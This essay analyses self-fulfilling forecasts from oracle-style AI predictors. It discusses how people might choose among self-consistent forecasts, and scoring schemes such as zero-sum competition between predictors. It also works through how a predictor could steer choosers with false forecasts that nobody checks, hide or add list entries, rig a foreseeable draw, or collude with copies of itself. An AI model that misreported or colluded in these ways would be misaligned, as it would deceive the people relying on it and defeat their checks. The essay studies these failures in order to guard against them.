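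In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss how an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, should choose between forecasts that would each come true if it gave them. Listing all of these forecasts would let people choose instead. If people trust an oracle enough, a forecast that share prices will rise makes them buy, and a forecast that prices will fall makes them sell, so either forecast would come true. Ideally, Rubi and Johannes write, the oracle would choose the forecast that was better for humanity, but it would then need the right values, and people hoped to avoid that problem by building oracles. They prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its forecasts, so that from its perspective only one answer is valid.

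Their objection concerns values in the AI itself. A person who chooses from a list of forecasts uses her own values, which is the main attraction of the six-step procedure. Among these sources, though, the idea of people choosing for themselves appears only in a passing remark by Heitzig about readers who narrow the set.

### Choosing a forecast that will not hold

An announcement of 0.8 is correct, but repeated revisions can magnify a small error in it. Suppose an adviser publishes a new forecast every week, correcting each time for the reaction to the last, and the first forecast is 0.79 instead of 0.8. The forecast falls to 0.74 after ten revisions and to just below one half after seventeen. A founder who picks 0.8 may therefore end up with either of the other two outcomes, depending on an error too small for her to notice.

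The scaffold could delete unstable entries. This does little harm in the startup example, where the founder prefers 0.9 anyway. In other cases, the filter can remove honest options that people might want. For example, if an analyst publishes one forecast on the eve of an election, nobody has time to revise it, so an unstable fixed point is as accurate as a stable one.

The filter can also leave an empty list. Suppose that raising the forecast probability of a traffic jam by one percentage point lowers the actual probability by two points. The slope is −2, so there is only one self-consistent forecast, and repeated correction overshoots it by more each time. The scaffold would mark that forecast as unstable and delete it. But if the relation were a straight line, a forecaster who moved only a third of the way towards each new answer would reach it in one step. Smaller corrections don't help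 with 0.8, because at any fixed point with a slope above 1 even a small correction leads further away.

It is therefore better to label unstable entries than to delete them. The label should also give the size of error a forecast can withstand, since the two stable entries differ greatly. The forecast of 0.1 can withstand an upward error of nearly 70 percentage points, while 0.9 can withstand a downward error of less than 10. But people then have to understand a technical warning before they choose.

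### When the list is too long

A list can have far more than three entries. In the random walk, every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent, so a grid of hundredths produces 51 entries for a single step. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lets the scaffold work with approximate solutions because real predictors are inexact. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the startup's list grows to fifteen entries: 0.10 and every hundredth from 0.78 to 0.91.

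The scaffold could shorten the list again by merging the upper fourteen entries into one, labelled "about 0.85", but this group would include forecasts from both basins. Grouping forecasts by basin would avoid this mistake, but the scaffold would then have to locate the boundary between the basins, at 0.8, precisely, and it introduced the tolerance because its estimates were imprecise.

The problem gets much worse when people ask several questions at once. Suppose an investment fund asks about ten startups like the founder's, none of which affects the others. Each has three self-consistent forecasts, so the ten together have 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Keeping only the stable ones leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is still too many for a committee to read. If the startups affect one another, the program can't build the joint list by combining ten short ones, so it has to search the joint forecasts directly.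 A grid search becomes impractical after a few questions.

When the forecast is a long text, the scaffold can only sample the self-consistent forecasts. It might start with many drafts and correct each one for its own effects until the draft stops changing. In the startup example, if the program picks its starting forecasts evenly at random between 0 and 1, each start has a four in five chance of ending at 0.1 and a one in five chance of ending at 0.9. Ten starts would have about an 11 per cent chance of missing 0.9, and twenty-one starts would have a chance of under 1 per cent. But if only one start in a million led to some good outcome, the program would need about 4.6 million starts to have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. For texts, nobody knows what share of starting drafts would lead to each self-consistent forecast.

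Someone therefore has to decide where the search begins, which forecasts count as the same, and how many the choosers see. A developer could publish these rules so that outsiders could check them, but the choosers would still see only the forecasts selected under those rules. People could also propose their own forecasts to be checked for self-consistency, so they would depend less on the search.

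### The list is also an announcement

Each entry is a forecast of what would happen if the scaffold announced only that number. People may respond differently to seeing the whole list.

Heitzig models this with a founder who is unsettled by ambiguity. Her reaction to a set of forecasts depends only on its lowest and highest values. If m is their midpoint and w the distance between them, the probability of success is

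(1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

For a single forecast w is zero and the formula reduces to g. A wider set pulls the result towards the baseline of 0.4. The full list runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so m is 0.5 and w is 0.8. Since g(0.5) is about 0.417, the probability is

0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4 ≈ 0.41.

The actual probability, 0.41, is not one of the listed values, so a founder who read that her chances were 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would have read three wrong numbers. Deleting the unstable entry, 0.8, would not change the range, because it lies between the other two. Heitzig's range from 0.10 to 0.90 is still correct, since it contains 0.41, but it gives her very little guidance.

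The same formula shows how much editing a public list can change the company's chances. If somebody removes 0.1 and publishes only 0.8 and 0.9, then m is 0.85, w is 0.1, and the probability of success is about 0.83. Leaving out one entry has doubled the company's chances, though both remaining entries are correct answers to their own what-if-announced queries. The formula is only an illustration, and Heitzig doesn't fit it to data. Real investors might find a wide list reassuring or ignore it. But any reaction to the list that differs from the reaction to a single number causes the same difficulty.

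One remedy is to let people choose in private and publish only the forecast they choose. This works if their own behaviour doesn't affect the outcome and nobody else learns what was on the list. The founder fails the first condition, because how hard she works depends on what she believes about her chances. In Heitzig's formula, hers is the reaction that affects the probability. Showing her the list in private would be enough to bring the probability to about 0.41, so somebody else would have to choose for her.

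Even a partial leak can spoil the chosen forecast. Suppose that a trustee picks 0.9, that nine-tenths of the reaction follows the published number, and that one-tenth follows the full list because some investors have seen it. Success then has a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.41 ≈ 0.85.

The announcement is now five percentage points too high. Announcing 0.85 instead would not fix this, because the reaction to that number would be lower still. With this much leakage, the only self-consistent forecast left is about 0.16. Both upper entries disappear once slightly more than 1 per cent of the reaction follows the list, because the original curve is only slightly above the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9.

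Keeping the entries secret doesn't hide the practice of choosing, either. If investors know that trustees usually pick the most cheerful forecast, they may be more cautious about a published 0.9 than they would be if the predictor had found no alternatives. The scaffold should therefore have the predictor estimate what would happen if 0.9 were announced and everyone knew that a trustee had picked it. The answers may define a different reaction function, with different fixed points. They are also harder to check, because the predictor has to estimate how people react to an institution that may never have existed before.

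### Who may choose

People other than the founder who asked the question have a stake in the answer. Her employees want the company to survive, a rival may want it to fail, and an investor who hopes to buy shares cheaply may prefer a gloomy forecast for a few months. In Rubi and Johannes's stock market example, a fund that had bet on falling prices would pick the forecast of a fall, and that forecast would be accurate.

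The worst case is a company that forecasts its own customers' behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a firm whose predictions have enough influence can profit both by predicting people better and by steering them towards more profitable behaviour. A complete list of self-consistent forecasts would give such a firm the ways it could steer its customers without publishing a false forecast.

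The people who will live with the outcome should therefore have a better claim to choose the forecast than someone who merely asked for it. A smoker who asks how likely she is to quit should make the choice herself if the result matters mainly to her. If depositors may lose their savings in a bank run, neither the bank's managers nor the newspaper that commissioned the forecast should choose alone.

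This principle conflicts with the need for secrecy because the people with the best claim to choose are often those whose reactions determine the outcome. The smoker's chance of quitting depends on what she believes, so showing her the list of forecasts changes the chance they are meant to predict. A stranger could see the list without affecting that chance, but would have no right to choose for her.

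One option is to delegate the choice to someone with a duty to act in the interest of the people affected. A doctor could choose for the smoker, or a regulator for the depositors. The delegate would publish an accurate forecast but would have to conceal that other forecasts would have been accurate too. The people affected could hold the delegate to account only after the list became public, and that disclosure would affect how they read the next forecast.

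People can also delegate the choice to a written standard. In the framework of Bengio's team, designers name a harmful event, and the scaffold withholds any forecast that would raise the log-odds of that event by at least a set threshold, compared with publishing nothing. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not.) Suppose the designers name the startup's failure and set the threshold at 1. The log-odds of failure are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, with no forecast and ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, after an announcement of 0.1. The rise is about 1.79, so the scaffold would withhold that forecast. It would allow a forecast of 0.9, which lowers the log-odds of failure.

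This protects the founder without showing her the list. But if the designers had named her rival's collapse as the harmful event, the same program might have blocked the forecast of 0.9. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the choice of event as one that people should make, and leaves open how to make it well. The comparison with silence also assumes that silence is the cautious option, which would be false if a forecast could prevent a disaster.

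The people affected could instead choose together, by vote or through a panel. A vote gives the result more authority than any trustee could, but the voters have to see the list. A small panel might keep the list secret, but then everyone else would have to trust the panel.

### Climate pathways as a precedent

Climate researchers already draw up alternatives for others to choose from. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In their model, researchers work with the people affected to define a problem, explore several combinations of goals and policies, and describe the consequences of each. They then publish the results for public debate, and policymakers decide. After a policy takes effect, researchers study its effects and revise the map.

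The authors' main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) working group that assesses ways of limiting climate change. Its 2014 report explored the implications of different levels of ambition without recommending one. The example comes from someone involved in the work, since Edenhofer had urged the group's writers in 2012 to act as cartographers. The authors say that the IPCC follows their model only to some extent.

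Setting out several pathways makes it harder for politicians to claim that science leaves them no alternative. Similarly, a list of forecasts would show the founder's backers that more than one outcome is possible. If they heard only the forecast of 0.1, they might attribute the company's failure to the company alone, when the forecast partly caused it.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch also give a reason for describing consequences broadly. In their hypothetical example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and its policies lead to heavy use of bioenergy. Growing the crops then causes emissions from changes in land use and threatens food supplies. The government has to add food security to its goals, and may even reconsider the 2°C target. People often find out what they want only when they see what it would involve. A founder who saw only three probabilities of success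 would have no chance to change her mind in this way.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept, however, that researchers can't explore every pathway and that their selection may be biased. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They also cite Roger Pielke's criticism of "stealth issue advocates", researchers whose reports favour one side without making their value judgements clear. A list of forecasts can be abused in the same way, and having a program compile it can make the selection look neutral.

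Their remedy is to involve policymakers and other interested groups in selecting the pathways, and to make sure that the selection reflects rival political goals. They don't settle how this participation should work. They call the mapping "an immense and time-consuming effort", and acknowledge that many governments probably don't want their policies critically evaluated. Governments that help select the pathways may therefore try to exclude embarrassing ones. Years of argument over the selection may be tolerable for climate policy, but not for someone who needs a forecast within days.

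Forecasts are harder to handle than climate pathways for two reasons. First, politicians can compromise between pathways, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch note that governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as it appears in the assessment. A committee split between announcing 0.1 and announcing 0.9 can't do the same, because if it announced 0.5, the startup's chance of success would be 0.417 and the forecast would be false.

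The second difference is that publishing an emissions pathway doesn't carry it out. Governments still have to pass laws and people have to build power stations, so the public can debate the pathways for years without any of them happening. A self-fulfilling forecast may come true just because readers believe it. If a city wanted its residents to vote on which forecast about a troubled bank to publish, it would first have to tell them that one of the accurate forecasts was a probable run, which could itself start a run.

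## Whether the predictor can steer the people who choose

A trustee who picks a forecast for the founder relies on the predictor for every forecast on the list but can check only the published one against what happens. A predictor can therefore steer people away from an option by giving false answers about it.

### A false forecast that nobody checks

Suppose people must choose between option A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and option B, which succeeds with probability 0.2. The predictor forecasts both, people take the one with the higher forecast, and the predictor's penalty is the squared error of its forecast for that option. If both forecasts are honest, people take A and the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the predictor instead gives a false forecast of 0.1 for A and an honest 0.2 for B, people take B and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The false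 forecast reduces the predictor's expected penalty by more than a third and the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2.

An auditor would find nothing wrong, because B succeeds one time in five, as forecast, and nobody ever tries A. The predictor can still gain by making events more predictable, because its forecast for A can lead people to choose B, which is easier to predict. Asking about each option separately was supposed to prevent this, on the grounds that a forecast of what follows from A can't change what follows from A.

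Rubi Hudson gives a medical example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring forecast is 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger the care. If it asks for one forecast with the care and one without, the best-scoring pair is an honest 90 per cent without it and a higher figure with it. The unit then concludes that the care would do harm and withholds it, so 90 per cent of these patients die.

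### Leaving a forecast off the list

In the founder's case, each possible announcement is an option, and the predictor forecasts what would happen if the trustee published it. If the predictor forecasts 0.85 for an announcement of 0.9, the scaffold leaves 0.9 off the list, so the trustee never publishes it.

A grid search would still detect a crossing just below 0.9 if the neighbouring answers were honest, so the predictor has to understate its answers across the whole range from 0.8 to 0.9. Understating them by half a percentage point is enough, as in the earlier example.

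Squared error gives the predictor no reason to hide this entry, since forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. But suppose another founder's best self-consistent forecast is 0.7 and her worst is 0.1. Publishing 0.7 brings an expected squared error of 0.21, so hiding it and publishing 0.1 instead would cut the predictor's expected penalty by more than half, to 0.09. This is the same problem as the false forecast about option A.

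A predictor could also add a false entry. If the trustee believed its claim that announcing certain success would make success certain, the expected squared error in the startup example would fall from 0.09 to 0.05. Adding this entry is riskier than omitting one because it would leave evidence that the claim was false. The trustee would publish the forecast, and one startup in twenty would then fail.

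### What it takes to make every answer honest

Economists met the same problem when designing markets. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the outcome of each of several actions. The organiser chooses an action based on those forecasts and cancels the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit the cancelled bets. For example, a company might be choosing between solar and wind power, with the market currently giving solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

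Each trader earns the amount by which she improves on the previous forecast's score. If the last trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns zero because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem for a single expert. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike and doesn't mark any of them as good. If people always take the option that looks best on the expert's forecasts, no such rule guarantees that they get both the best option and an honest forecast of it.

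Chen and colleagues worked out what honesty about every option requires. First, people must take each option with some positive probability, a condition known as full support. To see why, suppose that people's way of choosing gives A no chance at all, and take two experts who disagree only about A. Nothing that either expert believes about A affects the score she expects, so the same report is best for both. It can't be honest for both. (A lone expert allows some exceptions, but an arbitrarily small change in her forecasts is enough to bring back a positive probability for every option.)

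The second requirement is to divide the score by the probability with which people took the option. Let φ(a) be that probability for option a, r(a) the option's true chance of success, and p(a) the forecast. The expected penalty under squared error is then

Σ φ(a) × [(p(a) − r(a))² + r(a)(1 − r(a))] / φ(a) = Σ [(p(a) − r(a))² + r(a)(1 − r(a))],

where the sum runs over all the options. The probabilities φ(a) cancel. The forecasts still influence what people do, but the predictor gains nothing from that influence, and it minimises the sum by being honest about every option.

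Suppose people take the option with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time, and each penalty is divided by the probability that people take that option. Honest forecasts of A and B then have an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and forecasting A at 0.1 raises it to 0.57. Random choice would not be enough without the division, because the false forecast would still have a lower expected penalty than the honest one, about 0.17 against 0.25.

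Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless it counts for correspondingly more when the assistant grades it.

### What honesty costs

If an option has a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 20. In the example, an honest predictor's penalty is 0.26 in 95 cases out of 100, 0.8 in four and 12.8 in one. The standard deviation is about 1.25, three times the average penalty, so a developer needs many cases to tell a good predictor from a bad one. For an option with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the multiplier is 1,000. Hudson objects that arbitrarily small probabilities would require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

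People also have to carry out the worse option sometimes. If they take B 5 per cent of the time, the average chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.485, which many would accept. If the founder's trustee published 0.1 one time in twenty, her overall chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.86. But hardly anyone would let a bank run go ahead one time in twenty to keep a forecaster honest, and Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take bad actions may not be credible. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, only to trust that every option has a chance, but the organiser still has to give every option that chance.

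This problem is worse for a list of forecasts. Compiling one requires predictions for 101 possible announcements, nearly all of which would be false. To reward honesty about what follows an announcement of 0.5, somebody must occasionally announce 0.5, knowing that the true chance would then be 0.417. If each of the 100 other forecasts on the grid had one chance in a thousand of being published, about a tenth of everything published would be a test. Readers who knew about the tests would presumably trust all the forecasts less, which would change the reaction function that the tests were meant to measure.

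Even then, a small lie would add almost nothing to the predictor's expected penalty. Understating one answer by half a percentage point adds 0.005², or 0.000025. Hiding 0.9 takes eleven such answers on the grid, which add 0.000275 in total. That is enough to deter a predictor that optimizes only its score, but it would hardly deter one with any stake in the startup's failure.

Boutilier found in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) that experts with a stake in the decision have a clear incentive to misreport. His remedy is to compensate the expert for whatever she loses when people take a decision she dislikes. Calculating the compensation requires knowing what the expert wants, but the worry with an AI system is that it may have a goal nobody knows about.

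Some questions don't require anyone to take bad options. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes how to score advice against an outcome that doesn't depend on whether anyone follows it. For instance, advice to carry an umbrella can be checked against tomorrow's weather even if everyone ignores it. The founder can't use this method because her success depends on the announcement.

When there are several forecasters, their uncertainty about the decision can sometimes replace randomness in how it is made. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) models people who report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. The decision follows a fixed rule, but none of them can be sure what it will be, so each has a reason to report honestly about every possible decision. A single predictor that knows the rule doesn't have this uncertainty.

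### Paying the predictor for good outcomes

Othman and Sandholm's result covers only symmetric rules, so another solution is to specify which outcomes are good and reward them. Suppose the predictor receives one point if the chosen option succeeds, and its squared error is subtracted whether or not the option succeeds. If an option's true chance of success is r and the forecast is honest, the expected score is r − r(1 − r) = r². The predictor now expects 0.25 if people choose A and only 0.04 if they choose B, so it no longer gains by steering them to B.

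Chen and colleagues use the term "recommendation rule" for a rule that always leads the expert to recommend what people would most prefer. They prove that such a rule exists exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent people's preferences, which is true of anyone who maximises expected value. The simplest version gives one expert a share of the profits and asks her what to do. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a similar proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in which the expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to its value to the decision maker.

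Hudson mainly objects that people would have to write down what they value, which is often hard. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what people value or their ability to report it. For example, a predictor could earn a high reward by bringing about an outcome that leaves people too frightened to complain.

In the startup example, the bonus makes a published forecast of 0.9 worth 0.81 to the predictor and a forecast of 0.1 worth 0.01. The bonus fails the first test, as does a loss that falls when startups succeed. It also gives the predictor a reason to lie, because its expected score would rise to 0.90 if it persuaded the trustee that publishing a forecast of 1 would guarantee success.

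### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's own proposal keeps the scoring rule symmetric and lets people take the best option every time. At least two predictors forecast every option. With two, each predictor's score is its accuracy on the option people take minus its rival's accuracy on that option, so the scores always add up to zero. An option that is easy to predict raises both predictors' accuracy equally, so the subtraction cancels the advantage.

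People also need a way to choose when the predictors disagree. In the main version, they believe the more favourable forecast for each option and then take the option that looks best. The table shows what happens when both predictors honestly forecast B at 0.2 but may differ about A.

| First predictor's forecast for A | Second predictor's forecast for A | Option taken | First predictor's expected score |
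|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | A | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | B | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | +0.16 |

If only one predictor understates A, the decision doesn't change and that predictor loses 0.16. If both understate A, people choose B, but either predictor could then gain 0.16 by forecasting A accurately instead. Overstating B also fails, because a predictor that forecasts B at 0.6 leads people to choose B and then loses 0.16 to a rival with an accurate forecast.

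Hudson's theorem generalises these cases. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium people take the option they would have chosen had they known the truth. The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. If some forecast made an option look better than the best one really is, people would take an overrated option, and another predictor could expect to score above zero by forecasting it honestly. If some forecast understated the best option, another predictor could expect to score above zero by forecasting that option honestly, because people would then take it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this, and infers that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

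The result also helps when there are many forecasts to choose from. Ten independent startups, each with two stable forecasts, have 1,024 stable combinations. Hudson shows that people can find the best option by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining options would turn out better. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons. People may need only one comparison if they first ask a predictor which option they will end up choosing, and then compare that option with all the rest.

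But the founder's problem doesn't quite fit the theorem, because Hudson assumes that people choose from a fixed set of actions. The trustee may publish only self-fulfilling forecasts, and the predictors' answers determine which forecasts appear self-fulfilling. The same reasoning probably applies, since a predictor that hid that 0.9 was self-fulfilling by answering 0.85 would lose to a rival that answered 0.9, provided the trustee believed the rival. But it would lose by only 0.05², or 0.0025, and a predictor that shifted its answer by half a percentage point would lose by a hundredth of that.

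### Rivals that are mistaken, alike or in league

The assumption that every predictor knows the truth is strong. A comment on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, an online post that set out the idea, compares the proposal to Hanson's market without a subsidy. In a subsidised market, traders earn money by correcting the organiser's opening forecast. If that forecast is less accurate for some actions than for others, traders want the organiser to take the actions for which it is least accurate. The solar trader had this motive. A mistaken rival can create the same motive without a subsidy, which is why the assumption matters.

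With two predictors, Hudson also allows people to average the forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one. Suppose they do, and the rival is right about A but believes that B's chance is 0.4 when it is really 0.2. If the first predictor is honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, people take A, and both predictors score zero. If the first predictor forecasts zero for A, A's average falls to 0.25, people take B, and the first predictor scores 0.04 because of its rival's mistake about B. Its false forecast for A is never checked, because people didn't take A. The first predictor has steered them to the worse option, which the competition was meant to prevent.

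If people believed the more favourable forecast, this move would fail, because they would still accept the rival's honest 0.5 for A. But under the same rule, if the rival sincerely put B at 0.6, people would choose B no matter what the better-informed predictor told them.

Errors that both predictors share are worse. If both sincerely believe that A's chance is 0.1, they are in the third row of the table. People choose B, both predictors score zero, as they would if they were right, and no better-informed rival can gain from the mistake. Two models that learned from the same data will probably share many mistakes, and two copies of one model will share nearly all of them.

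Collusion leads to the same row. Two predictors can't both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores add up to zero. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* uses this to show that honest choices survive even when groups of predictors change their reports together to raise their scores. But if both predictors want people to take B for some other reason, understating A doesn't lower their scores as long as they both stick to it. Breaking ranks would gain a predictor 0.16, which may tempt one that cares about its score. Copies of one model, though, might each expect the other to stick to the plan.

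Even without mistakes or collusion, the competition does little to keep forecasts accurate for options that people reject. Suppose people are going to take A. To expose its rival's false forecast for B, a predictor would have to get people to take B by forecasting it above 0.5. That inaccurate forecast would lower its score by at least (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, which is more than it could gain from a rival whose forecast for B was anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Any rival forecast in that range can therefore persist in equilibrium. The logarithmic rule penalizes near-certainty so heavily that a forecast for B below about 0.036 would be worth exposing.

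People who want reliable forecasts for more options can choose at random among the options they are willing to accept. Hudson shows that, under certain conditions on how they choose, the predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of these options. This improves on the full-support requirement because people never have to take an option they consider disastrous. Always choosing an option on which the predictors disagree would make honesty strictly optimal for every option, but real predictors are slightly noisy, so people would end up with an arbitrary option.

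### Experiments with simulated users

Hudson tested the competition in a small simulated environment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecasts. The training procedure deliberately taught the predictor to exploit its influence by factoring how each forecast changed the user's choice into the model's updates.

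One group of models trained this way without any safeguard. A second group competed against frozen copies of themselves that made identical predictions. Each model in a third group generated two slightly different predictions by randomly switching off parts of its network, and the two predictions competed.

The models without a safeguard became the most accurate about the actions users took, because they steered users toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and users' results stopped improving at that point. When models competed, accuracy across all actions and benefits to users both kept rising. The differences between the competing models and those without a safeguard were statistically significant.

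In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition between identical predictions did no better than removing the reward. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate side an incentive to get people to choose the disputed action.

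The experiments support the general idea more than they support the theorem. In the main experiments, the user had some chance of choosing each action, so even the forecasts for unattractive actions were sometimes tested against outcomes. The theorem's most impressive claim is about people who always take the best option, and their choices never test the forecasts for the other options. Hudson obtained similar results when users chose only among the better half of the actions, which is closer to that case but still involves chance. Both sides of each competition also came from one model, so the experiments provide little evidence about rivals that are built independently or that collude.

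### Predictors that never receive a score for released answers

The argument so far assumes that the predictor benefits from a better score on the option people choose. Bengio's team would reply that theirs doesn't, because it trains on a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for a forecast it releases. If the dataset includes past cases of both A and B, a model that forecasts A at 0.1 fits those cases badly, and people's later decisions don't make up for that poor fit. Heitzig says the same of his own design, in which a search program chooses what to report. The network is therefore trained only for accuracy, as long as no correction passes back through the program's choice.

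This reply removes the reward for steering without requiring rivals or random choices, but it is less clear that it settles how the trained model will behave. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. A model that only forecasts and a model that picks its forecasts for their effects could therefore perform equally well in training and differ only after release. Hudson adds that a model might learn to search internally for high-scoring predictions, and would then keep doing so when its predictions have influence. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on data where predictions have no effect can produce incentives that generalise in the right way.

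Neither side has tested this on a capable system, but Hudson's second experiment offers a little evidence for each. Removing the reward for influence, which Hudson likens to training on historical data, reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Competition between differing predictions reduced it faster and further. But a predictor that was never rewarded for influence should steer less than one that has to unlearn steering, so fixed-data training seems the stronger safeguard against deliberate misreporting, with competition as a possible addition.

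### Reactions to announcements that nobody made

Even a predictor without the goal of steering people can be wrong about the options they don't take. Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate people's reactions to other reports, when outcomes follow only the report actually made. His design makes this harder because the predictor must estimate reactions to sets of probabilities as well as to single numbers. There are 5,151 intervals with endpoints in whole hundredths, and each question yields an outcome for only one of them.

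The missing outcomes also let some errors last longer than others. If an honest predictor overrates an option, people take it and the results expose the mistake, but people avoid an underrated option, so there are no results to correct the forecast. Someone who sincerely but wrongly put A's chance of success at 0.1 would see B succeed one time in five, year after year, and have no reason to reconsider.

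The founder could lose her best forecast in the same way. Suppose that every startup like hers has so far received a forecast close to 0.1. The records would correctly show that, near 0.1, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of success by about half a point. A predictor that extended this line would estimate that announcing 0.9 gives a 0.49 chance of success. It would therefore leave 0.9 off the list, and 0.1 would be the only entry. Each time a trustee published 0.1, the result would fit the line.

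## Drawing the forecast by lot

The scaffold compiles the list of forecasts as before, then publishes one entry picked by a random source. The main purpose is to ensure that neither the predictor nor a trustee chooses the outcome. The lottery would also help the founder learn which forecasts come true. If nobody ever announces 0.9, the founder never learns whether it would have come true, but a lottery would publish each listed forecast now and then. It can't publish a forecast that an error has already kept off the list.

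### What the draw takes from the predictor

The scaffold gives each listed forecast a weight, which is its chance of being drawn, and the weights add up to 1. Once the list is final, the predictor's preferences can't change those chances. If the founder's list contains 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 with equal weights, 0.1 has a one-in-three chance of being drawn, whether the predictor has a hidden preference for her to fail or to succeed.

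This holds only if the predictor can neither influence the random source nor foresee its result. Foresight alone would be enough to rig the draw. Suppose the scaffold lists the forecasts in ascending order, divides the range from 0 to 1 equally among them, and then draws the random number 0.4. With three entries, 0.4 falls in the second third and selects the second entry, 0.8. A predictor that could predict the number in advance could give one false answer that added an entry at 0.09. With four entries, 0.4 would fall in the second quarter and select 0.1 instead.

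The scaffold should therefore record the final list before the draw and take its random number from dice or electronic noise. An ordinary software generator is a worse source, because its numbers follow from a starting value that a capable predictor might know or work out.

The draw works best in the random walk described earlier, where every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent. If the scaffold draws a new forecast uniformly from that range before each step, the marker moves right half the time on average. After 100 moves, it has about a 5 per cent chance of being at 10, the same as if the predictor had always forecast one half. Without the draw, even a consequence-invariant predictor could steer the marker to zero, where it would be after 100 moves about two thirds of the time. The draw cuts that to about 8 per cent.

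But the walk's forecasts are spread evenly around one half, so hardly anyone would dispute how to weight them. The founder's three forecasts are not symmetric in this way.

### Choosing the weights

Weighting her three forecasts equally gives an average chance of success of (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. Someone could reasonably object that 0.8 should have no weight because it is unstable, which lowers the average to 0.5. Instead of setting weights directly, the scaffold could start from a random forecast and correct it repeatedly until it settles. Four fifths of the starting points lead to 0.1 and one fifth to 0.9, so the average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

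"A random forecast" can mean more than one thing. The scaffold could draw the starting point uniformly in log-odds instead of probability, say between the log-odds of 0.01 and 0.99. This makes starting points near 0 and 1 more likely, so the share above 0.8 rises from 20 per cent to 35 per cent.

| How the scaffold draws | Chance of 0.1 | Chance of 0.8 | Chance of 0.9 | Average chance of success |
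|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights on the two stable forecasts | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random start, even in probability | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Random start, even in log-odds | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

A lottery is not neutral merely because it is random. None of the four random procedures is defined in terms of success or failure, yet the founder's average chance under the first is more than twice her chance under the third. Her rival would argue for the third and could call it the most natural, because it follows how people react. With a lottery, whoever sets the weights gains the discretion that Heitzig wants to remove. This may be an improvement, since people can publish the weights and argue about them beforehand.

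Equal weights also depend on what counts as one entry, and a very small change in the tolerance can shift the odds considerably. A tolerance of 0.50 percentage points produces a list of fifteen entries, fourteen of them between 0.78 and 0.91. An equal draw from this list gives the founder an average chance of success of about 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the exact list. Raising the tolerance to 0.51 percentage points adds 0.09 and 0.11 to the list. Three of the seventeen entries are then low, instead of one of fifteen, and her average chance falls to about 0.71.

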